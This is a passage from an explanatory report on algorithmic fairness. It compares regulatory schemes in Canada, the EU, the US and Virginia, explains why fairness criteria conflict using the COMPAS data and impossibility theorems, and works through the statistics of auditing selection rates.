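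Departments score themselves and have room to do so favourably. On the later form, officials used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including one on why the model would have little impact on equality. Under the instructions, officials who do not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that has investigated less can end up with a lower risk level. On both forms, the department said it had a process for testing its data for bias, but it had not published the process or carried out a gender-based analysis of the data.

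Still, the questionnaire takes few resources, and it leaves a public record that outsiders can criticise in this much detail. Canada also keeps revising it. The officials who run it call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The May 2026 edition has 65 risk questions, up from 51, and a maximum of 169 points. It covers how a system uses protected characteristics and how well the system performs for people with different backgrounds, although data still carries the most points (55).

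The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior staff, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A draft from autumn 2024, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required departments to log complaints and cases where staff overruled a system, and to use these records to find problems.

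The deduction for precautions usually makes little difference. Public Services and Procurement Canada used it to lower one system's score from 54 points to 46, which left the system at Level II. But a system with a raw score of 55% would drop to 47%, moving from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision.

### Lists and definitions instead of scores

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use rather than by points. It treats systems for sensitive uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and deciding who gets public benefits. Unless its system profiles people, a vendor can avoid this classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. High-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

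Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. According to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, this duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or insurance. A private employer outside these groups does not have to make this assessment when it uses a high-risk hiring tool.

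The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. CECU gave the start date as August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

US federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memo defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test these uses before deployment, write an impact assessment and keep monitoring them. They had a year to comply. Canada's rules, by contrast, expressly include tools that only inform a decision.

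The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* requires state agencies to test any AI system that affects individuals for bias, and the system's risk rating determines how often they repeat the tests. High-risk systems need daily automated monitoring and a formal assessment every month, while low-risk systems need monthly monitoring and an assessment twice a year. If tests find a disparity that the agency cannot legally justify, the agency must fix it before deploying the system.

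| Scheme | What puts a system in a higher category | Main consequence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | A points score | Outside review, notice and human decisions, depending on level | In force, amended June 2025 |
| EU AI Act | A use on the Act's list | Duties for vendors and deployers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US memo M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring | Issued April 2025 |
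| Virginia's guidebook | A risk rating | More frequent bias tests | Testing already mandatory |

The choice of method can change how a system is classified. The Canadian unemployment model is in Canada's lowest level but could be in the top category of both the EU and US schemes. In the EU it would probably be high-risk, because it helps a public authority decide how much benefit people receive. A US agency would find it hard to argue that the output merely informs a decision, since staff close most files marked as unchanged without looking at them. Lists and definitions, however, can miss a harmful system whose use nobody thought to include. A questionnaire required for every system is more likely to catch it, provided officials answer honestly.

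### Choosing the groups and the harm

Even in a high-risk system, staff cannot test everything. Virginia's guidebook lists 17 characteristics that state and federal law protect. These form 136 possible pairs, even before anyone divides age or ethnicity into groups. For each characteristic, the agency records whether it appears in the data, whether it could affect outcomes and whether it needs testing. Staff also look for proxies and consider the history of discrimination in the field where the system is used.

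The guidebook recommends at least 100 people per group, although its own example of combined groups includes 45 younger women and 67 older women. It does not let agencies skip testing because a group is small or because they have no data on a characteristic. Without this rule, the groups with the poorest data would be the least likely to be tested.

The harm to test for depends on the system's purpose. For fraud detection, the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics directs attention to honest people the system flags, and for benefits, to people it wrongly turns down. For hiring, agencies compare selection rates at each stage. For the Canadian model, this approach would mean checking whether, among people who were owed more money, the model marked some groups' files as unchanged more often than others'.

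Delays can also be a harm. Canada's immigration department has a model that can confirm a student's eligibility for a study permit extension but cannot refuse an application. It sends any application it cannot approve to an officer, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). Extensions took 162 days on average when the department announced the model. If the model recognised one group's applications as routine less often, those students could wait longer even if officers eventually approved them all. Checking only refusals would miss this delay. The department says it will compare error rates between demographic groups.

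*Fairness in Publicly Funded Services*, an Israeli review by the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute, recommends that public bodies start from a system's objectives and choose a definition of fairness at the outset, because early design decisions limit what they can fix later. The American software that picked patients for extra care supports this advice, since its developers would have found the disparity only by asking whether the programme was meant to save money or help the sickest patients.

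### What practitioners put first

Companies often give fairness lower priority than other work. In a survey of more than 1,000 companies reported in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*, 51% considered privacy and data governance a relevant risk of using AI, but only 29% said so of fairness. Companies that do not see fairness as a risk are unlikely to pay to test for it.

Interview studies help explain the low priority. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of another 267. Teams often learned about a fairness problem only when customers complained or journalists wrote about it. Relying on complaints and press coverage favours groups that complain effectively, and rejected job applicants rarely know enough to complain.

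For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams struggled to decide which groups to test, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. This is a particular problem in decision support, where the customer is usually the employer or benefit office, not the person the system scores.

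More recent interviews suggest that little has changed. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 16 of 26 practitioners put functional features ahead of fairness. Five gave fairness equal or higher priority, three neglected it completely and two said it depended on the context. Delivery deadlines and the model's overall performance also took priority over fairness. Only three of the 26 reported using explicit fairness metrics, so most of the others would have struggled to notice a disparity even if they cared about it.

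For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners, who often had to justify work on fairness against deadlines, budgets and performance targets. Several wanted standardised oversight like that in the EU's AI Act, because without it each team decides for itself what fairness requires. Samples this small are weak evidence of how common each attitude is. They may also make the industry look better than it is, because people who agree to an interview about bias probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

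### Britain's duty to find out

Legal duties can lead organisations to give fairness checks higher priority, because skipping them becomes risky. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, British public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty also covers private bodies when they carry out public functions, but not ordinary employers or lenders.

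The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software in 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The force had been trialling live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued. The court ruled that the force had breached the duty because it had never made sure, either itself or through an independent check, that the software was not biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that the force still had to meet its own duty.

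The breach was the failure to find out whether the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The ruling therefore matters to any public body that buys a system and relies on the vendor's assurances. Other governments try to prevent the same problem through contracts. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to test proprietary software, and Virginia tells agencies to treat a vendor's failure to supply test results as a red flag.

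However, the duty requires an authority to investigate and think seriously about what it finds, but does not require a particular outcome. An authority that finds a disparity and has good reasons to accept it may have complied, though someone could still sue it for indirect discrimination.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, the pressure to check for bias came mostly from disparate impact law. As recently as April 2024, federal agencies warned in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing civil rights law applied fully to automated systems. They listed unrepresentative data, opaque models and poor understanding of the setting where a system is used as sources of unlawful discrimination.

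President Trump reversed this position in an executive order of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. The order's main argument is that the doctrine all but presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, even if nobody intended any and everyone had the same opportunity. It also makes the objection that the Justice Department later repeated, that liability pushes employers to hire by race, and concludes that the doctrine conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. The closed employment cases, the repealed Justice Department rules and the new lending rule all followed from this order. (Federal rules on the political neutrality of language models are a separate matter.)

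Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September 2026 with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that a president cannot rewrite Congress's laws by executive order, and that state protections remain enforceable in any case. They also dispute the claim that the doctrine punishes every difference in outcomes, since it forbids only unjustified ones. Their strongest argument is that looking at effects can expose both well-hidden deliberate discrimination and prejudice that people do not recognise in themselves.

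The federal retreat removes one reason for companies to test for bias, while the legal risks of testing remain. An audit that finds a disparity creates a document that a rejected applicant could use in court, and a company that responds by adjusting scores by race could face a claim of intentional discrimination. A cautious lawyer might now advise a company not to measure disparities at all, which the Bridges ruling does not allow British public bodies to do.

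That advice would still be risky for a company that operates nationwide. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are among those who signed the guidance, which creates no new obligations but shows that these states intend to enforce existing ones. Applicants can also bring their own claims under Title VII. Virginia's attorney general did not sign the guidance, but the state's guidebook still directs agencies to test for disparate impact, starting with the four-fifths rule. That rule comes from the federal hiring guidelines that the EEOC now wants to withdraw.

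## Which fairness criteria conflict, and why?

Agencies that follow Virginia's guidebook begin by comparing selection rates between groups. An agency that instead compared error rates, or how often its flags were correct, could reach the opposite conclusion about the same system. Better engineering usually cannot resolve this disagreement. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another and the predictions are imperfect, it is arithmetically impossible for a system to meet all the common fairness criteria at once.

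### Four criteria for comparing groups

In the formulas below, P is probability, A and B are two groups, and "true" means that the predicted outcome actually holds, for instance that a claim is invalid.

| Criterion | Formula | Complaint it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(flag, given A) = P(flag, given B) | The office checks people in my group more often. |
| Equalised odds | P(flag, given not true and A) = P(flag, given not true and B), and P(flag, given true and A) = P(flag, given true and B) | Honest people in my group face more checks than honest people in the other group. |
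| Predictive parity | P(true, given flag and A) = P(true, given flag and B) | Flags on my group are wrong more often. |
| Calibration | P(true, given score s and A) = P(true, given score s and B), for every s | The same score overstates the risk for my group. |

Demographic parity doesn't depend on whether the flags are correct, so the benefit office could satisfy it by choosing group A's claims carefully and group B's at random. Ferrara describes a subtler failure, in which a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel out in the selection rate, but the model still treats members of the group differently. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

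Equalised odds requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across groups. If a system selects claimants for checks, for example, honest claimants should have the same chance of being checked whichever group they belong to, and the same applies among dishonest claimants. Some people require only one of the rates to match, usually the one for the more harmful error.

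Predictive parity means that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the flagged person belongs to. Economists make a similar comparison in the outcome test, which they use to look for bias in human decisions.

If calibration fails, whoever reads the scores has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. But calibration applies only to scores, so calibrated scores can still produce flags with unequal precision. Suppose a tool gives only two scores above the threshold, 0.3 and 0.9, and both are accurate in both groups. Of 100 flagged people in group A, 80 have the lower score, so 42 of the flags are correct (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.9). Of 100 flagged people in group B, 80 have the higher score, so 78 of the flags are correct (20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.9).

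A lender can also discriminate with calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, who mostly live in areas where more borrowers default. The bank scores everyone by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White borrowers within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank rejects many Black applicants it could have identified as safe. The practice resembles redlining, in which American lenders refused to serve whole neighbourhoods.

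### Criteria for individuals

A person can have a valid complaint even when the averages for their group look fine. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* that this is harder to put into practice than a group criterion, because people disagree about what makes two individuals similar. For example, a bank may consider two loan applicants with the same income similar until it learns that one of them supports four children.

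Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group, with any resulting differences in their life, such as their schooling. This requires much more than deleting the characteristic from the data. It can have odd results, as Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. If a college selects students by test score, and an applicant of a different race might have had any other score, the college must treat each applicant like the possible versions of them with higher and lower scores. It can do this only by admitting everyone with the same probability. This result depends on the assumption that any other score was possible. If race shifted every score by the same fixed amount, the college could comply by setting a different cut-off for each race.

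### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known clash between these criteria concerns COMPAS, software from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the software was biased against Black people. It opens with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanours had picked up a child's bike and scooter, and scored 8. A 41-year-old White man who had served time for armed robbery had shoplifted some tools, and scored 3. Over the next two years, the man broke into a warehouse and stole electronics, while the woman faced no new charges.

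Two cases picked by journalists cannot show how common such errors are. Stronger evidence comes from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which accompanied the article. The analysis treated a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
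| Flagged and did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica objected to COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Among those who did reoffend, it failed to flag White defendants far more often. A stricter threshold did not remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as White ones to be flagged.

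Criminal history explains only part of the difference. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72.

Northpointe reanalysed the newsroom's data and rejected the finding of racial bias. Its defence, in Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, relied partly on predictive parity. A flag was correct for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants, so if anything it was slightly stronger evidence about a Black defendant. (Low scores were slightly less reliable for Black defendants, 35% of whom reoffended despite a low score, compared with 29% of White defendants.)

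Both calculations were right. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, who were 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants it flagged. The 45% matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged, while the 37% matters most to a judge deciding how far to trust a flag.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is a share of people with the same outcome, so the racial gap in false positives remains after the correction. But if those rates stay as ProPublica measured them, the corrected reoffending rate would lower overall precision, the share of flagged people who reoffended, from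 61% to about 52%.

### Why equal precision leads to unequal error rates

Northpointe could not have equalised the two groups' error rates while keeping precision equal, because the groups had different base rates. Chouldechova showed this with a formula that links the base rate (p), precision (positive predictive value, PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

Take a group of N people. The outcome is true for N × p of them, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of these, so it makes N × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. With precision of 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people for whom the outcome is not true gives the false positive rate:

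FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, only the first term in the formula differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a system has 60% precision and catches 60% of true cases in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate is 50% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The last column shows what happens if the organisation raises group 2's false positive rate to match group 1's without catching any more true cases.

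| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 27% |

Matching the rates in this way puts another 240 people in group 2 through a needless check and helps nobody in group 1. The organisation could instead lower group 1's false positive rate to 10%, but if precision stayed at 60%, the system would catch 75 of the group's 500 true cases instead of 300. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS's flags were exactly as precise for Black defendants as for White defendants, equalising false positive rates in the same way would raise the share of Black reoffenders it misses from 28% to around 70%.

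The formula also explains the gap in the COMPAS figures. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The base rate term was 1.63 times as high, and the share of reoffenders caught was 1.38 times as high. Precision was slightly better for Black defendants, which multiplied the ratio by 0.85 (1.63 × 1.38 × 0.85 = 1.91). If COMPAS had matched its precision and share of reoffenders caught for Black defendants in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been about 27% for White defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

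Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria for much the same reason. A system that catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else in each group satisfies equalised odds. But it flags 350 people in group 1 (300 correctly and 50 wrongly) and 200 in group 2 (120 correctly and 80 wrongly). If it instead flagged 300 people in each group with 60% precision, it would catch 180 true cases in each, which is 36% of those in group 1 and 90% of those in group 2.

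### The same conflict in scores

An organisation cannot escape the conflict by giving officials a score and letting them decide what to do with it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that are estimates of probability, and three conditions that such scores might have to meet:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that the outcome is true for 30% of the people who score 0.3, for example.
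- People for whom the outcome is not true have the same average score in both groups.
- People for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions are versions of equalised odds for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people for whom the outcome is false, and y the average score of people for whom it is true. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Rearranging this gives x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p). If two groups have the same x and y, they must therefore have the same base rate. For instance, if the base rates are 50% and 20% and true cases average 0.7 in both groups, everyone else averages 0.3 in the first group and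 0.075 in the second.

Perfect prediction is an exception because x is then 0 and y is 1, which satisfies the original equation at any base rate. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee that a given system meets them. The simplest way to meet all three is to give everyone the same score, which would be useless for distinguishing between people.

Neither exception is likely to help a benefit office or a court, because nobody can predict fraud or reoffending perfectly, and groups that differ in age, income or policing rarely have identical base rates. The proof applies to any method of estimating risk, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict, although outsiders may find it harder to detect if the judge never writes the estimates down.

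### How much room is left

Some existing gaps may be avoidable despite these results. DWP's model, for example, did badly for claimants aged 55 to 65 on both selection rate and precision. A better model could improve both, so DWP could not cite an impossibility theorem to justify leaving them unchanged.

Better predictions can narrow the gap in error rates without losing predictive parity. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates were 40% and 10%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If precision and the share of true cases caught both rose from 60% to 80% in each group, the false positive rates would fall to 20% and 5%, halving the gap. Both groups and the organisation would benefit, but information that improves predictions this much is hard to find.

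An organisation can also accept small gaps on several criteria instead of exact equality on one. Chouldechova shows that allowing even slightly unequal precision greatly widens the range of possible error rates. With the COMPAS figures, both error rates for Black defendants could match those for White defendants if precision were about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. Some people might well prefer an 11-point gap in precision to a 21-point gap in false positive rates. These numbers are consistent with one another, but the available data might not support a model that achieves them.

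Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which a system can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or its predictions are nearly perfect. An organisation can compromise between the conditions, but if its groups have very different base rates, it will still have to decide which gap to tolerate.

### The case against equal error rates

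Corbett-Davies and colleagues propose that organisations estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone, rather than try to equalise error rates. The threshold should depend on the benefits and harms of acting. For example, if preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is at least 25%.

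Their main example is diabetes screening. In survey data on about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, which violates demographic parity. Among people without diabetes, the screening rates are 79% and 67%, so false positive rates differ too. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they need, and some White Americans would get an unnecessary one.

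The error rates differ here even though doctors hold everyone to the same standard. Doctors apply the same standard if they treat people close to the threshold alike, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far above or below it. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A group with more high-risk members will usually have a higher false positive rate, because more of its healthy members will be above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every pattern of risk, the policy that is best for patients violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

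An organisation could also equalise false positive rates by making its predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending from the Broward County data, then averaged the scores for Black defendants over larger and larger groups of people. The false positive rates matched only when these scores were barely better than random. This helped no one, because the highest-risk Black defendants were then no more likely to be in jail than many lower-risk ones.

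A group's false positive rate can even fall because the authorities treat that group worse. Suppose police start arresting people from group 1 for minor drug offences, adding 500 people whom the system does not flag and who do not reoffend. The system still wrongly flags 200 people, but the number who do not reoffend has risen from 500 to 1,000, so the false positive rate drops from 40% to 20%.

Accurate estimates may also require a protected characteristic as an input. The COMPAS scores used in Broward County did not take sex into account, and about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5, so a court that used the same cut-off for both would hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin therefore uses separate risk tools for women and men. But some laws forbid this, and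 Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that the political and social benefits of ignoring a characteristic can outweigh the loss of accuracy.

### Replies to that case

The strongest reply is that a diabetes test benefits the person who takes it, while detention and fraud checks burden one person for the benefit of others. A defendant who would not have reoffended gets little comfort from knowing that the court applied the same threshold to everyone. If such defendants are twice as likely to go to jail in one group as in another, that group bears more of the burden of keeping the public safe. Kleinberg and colleagues write that its innocent members "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

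Corbett-Davies and Goel have a partial answer. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so much of the benefit of detaining high-risk people goes to their own community. Suppose 25% is the right threshold for everyone. In the Broward County data, equalising false positive rates with the smallest overall loss would mean a threshold of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Black communities would then be exposed to more crime. This is a good reason for a community to care about accuracy, but the added safety does not compensate someone who is wrongly jailed.

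Another reply is that a single threshold is fair only if the risk estimates are accurate. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, a model trained on arrests will overstate that group's risk relative to others, and a 25% threshold on the score will correspond to a lower true risk for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and say there is no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences, because police records of violent crime are probably less distorted.

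The mathematical case is also weaker when people disagree about an organisation's aims, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede is probably usual. They simulated a college with a million applicants, places for a quarter of them, and staff who wanted both well-prepared students and a diverse class. Each of the five criteria they tested led to a class that was less prepared and less diverse than the college could have had. But those criteria, like counterfactual fairness, concerned cause and effect. The researchers acknowledge that their general theorem for competing aims does not extend to demographic parity or equal false positive rates. They also show that when aims compete, the best policies may set different thresholds for different groups.

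The critics have a good case against making equal error rates a legal requirement, as a failed 2019 Idaho bill would have done for tools used before trial. Their case against reporting error rates is much weaker. A group's false positive rate measures how often the system wrongly flags innocent members of that group, even though a higher rate does not prove that the organisation holds the group to a stricter standard.

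### Choosing a criterion

The choice of criterion should depend first on whether a flag leads to a penalty, where false positives usually matter most, or to help, where false negatives do. Chouldechova considers a rule under which flagged defendants receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If penalties ranged from no jail to 12 months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than White defendants who did not, based on the COMPAS figures.

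The natural test for the American software that picked patients for extra care would have been whether equally sick Black and White patients had the same chance of being picked. An organisation that offers help also has to decide how to express gaps between groups, especially if it cannot help everyone. Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that if an agency serves people in order of priority, relative gaps between groups can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink.

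For example, suppose 1,000 people need housing support, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. An assessment gives top priority to 80 people from group A and 20 from group B. The agency helps these 100 first, then chooses at random among the other 900. If it has fewer than 100 places, it chooses at random among the top-priority cases.

| Places available | Helped in group A | Helped in group B | Difference | Ratio |
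|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 58% | 52% | 6 points | 1.1 |
| 100 | 16% | 4% | 12 points | 4 |
| 50 | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 4 |

Cutting the number of places from 550 to 50, without changing how need is assessed, leaves the percentage-point difference between the two groups' selection rates unchanged but raises the ratio from about 1.1 to 4. The difference alone doesn't show how much worse group B's relative chances have become, and an agency that reported only the ratio would miss that it was now turning away almost everyone in both groups.

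Predictive parity and calibration matter most when someone relies on the output to judge a case. A judge who sees a COMPAS score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. In DWP's system, staff do not see the score, so miscalibration affects claimants mainly by changing who is referred.

The choice of criterion also depends on whether the organisation trusts its recorded outcomes, because equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all treat them as the truth. Chouldechova warns that arrests are an incomplete record of crime, since American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others, a fairness test based on arrests could give the wrong result.

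Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 400 people in each group reoffend. The system flags 400 people in each group, 240 of them correctly. Police catch every reoffender in the first group but only half of those in the second, whether or not the system flagged them.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
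| Apparent precision | 60% | 30% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 27% | 35% |

The system looks biased against the lightly policed group when judged by the records. If an organisation responded by raising the threshold for that group, it would create a disparity where none existed. Demographic parity gives the right answer here because it does not use the label, which is the best argument for it when records are unreliable. However, it would give the wrong answer if the groups really reoffended at different rates.

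### Who should decide

No theorem can determine how many checks on honest people are worth one more detected fraud, or which group should bear the remaining errors. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation. Luo and colleagues point out that technical staff or regulators usually choose the criterion, often by picking one standard measure and applying it to each protected characteristic. They have the expertise, but an organisation that assesses its own system may be tempted to choose a criterion that the system already meets. Legislators have more authority, but a single rule for every system would not reflect the differences between a fraud check and an offer of help.

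Luo and colleagues tested whether people without training in AI could set fairness criteria themselves. They asked 18 members of the public what fairness meant to them in credit rating, explained eight existing measures, and helped each person turn their ideas into something a computer could calculate. The sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

The participants came up with a wide range of criteria, some of which the standard measures would miss. One measured how often the model recognised good credit risks among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. Others concerned how the model reached its results, for example requiring that being a foreign worker count for less than credit history. The participants were a small group recruited through a university, and a researcher helped them, so the study shows that lay people can devise fairness criteria with support, but not which criteria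 the wider public would choose. An organisation using this approach would also have to reconcile the participants' different criteria.

It is still worth consulting the people a system scores, because they know how a wrong flag harms them. Before it sees the results, an organisation can also publish its criterion, its reasons and the largest gap it will accept, which makes the choice more credible.

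## How is bias measured from decision records?

Once an organisation has chosen a fairness criterion, it can use records of past decisions to check whether a system meets it. The calculation takes minutes, but deciding what counts as a case, which groups to compare, and how far to trust the recorded outcomes takes longer and leaves more room for error.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose an employer uses software that reads job applications and recommends people for interview. In one hiring round, it recommended 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women.

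An auditor starts with a question specific enough to answer from the records, with a defined outcome and two groups to compare. For example, the auditor can test demographic parity by asking whether the software recommends women less often than men. Testing predictive parity means asking whether the recommended women did as well at interview as the recommended men, which also requires the interview results.

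The auditor then chooses the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one case. Suppose 20 of the 100 applications from women came from one woman, who applied for every vacancy and never got a recommendation. If the auditor counts people instead of applications, the software recommended 35 of 81 women, or 43%, and the gap with men shrinks by more than half. The usual formulas for uncertainty also apply only when cases are independent, and 20 applications from one person are not.

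Next, the auditor picks a comparison group. If the records cover six ethnic groups, the auditor could compare the others with the largest group, which gives the most stable ratios, or with the group the software recommends most often, which shows the widest gap. Choosing a comparison group does not imply that the software treats that group well.

If all 200 applications came from different people, the selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. This is below 0.80, the warning level under the four-fifths rule.

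With only 100 people in each group, however, chance could have produced part of the gap. A confidence interval shows how large that part might be. Statisticians usually calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends on the four counts:

√(1/35 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = 0.169

For a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies this by 1.96 to get 0.331, then divides and multiplies the ratio by e^0.331, which is 1.39. The interval runs from 0.50 to 0.97. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true ratio. (Even an auditor with records of every applicant needs an interval, because the question is how the software treats women in general, and another round would bring different applicants.)

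| Women recommended | Men recommended | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| 350 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| 47,500 of 100,000 | 50,000 of 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The ratios in the first two rows are both below the four-fifths rule's warning level of 0.80, but the evidence is much stronger in the second. The interval in the first row excludes 1, so the software probably does recommend women less often, but it includes 0.80, so the true ratio could be on either side of the warning level. The second row has ten times as many people, and its whole interval is below 0.80.

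The rule often raises false alarms when groups are small. If the software recommended men and women at the same underlying rate of 50%, and 20 of each applied, the ratio for women would still fall below 0.80 in 23% of hiring rounds. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen.

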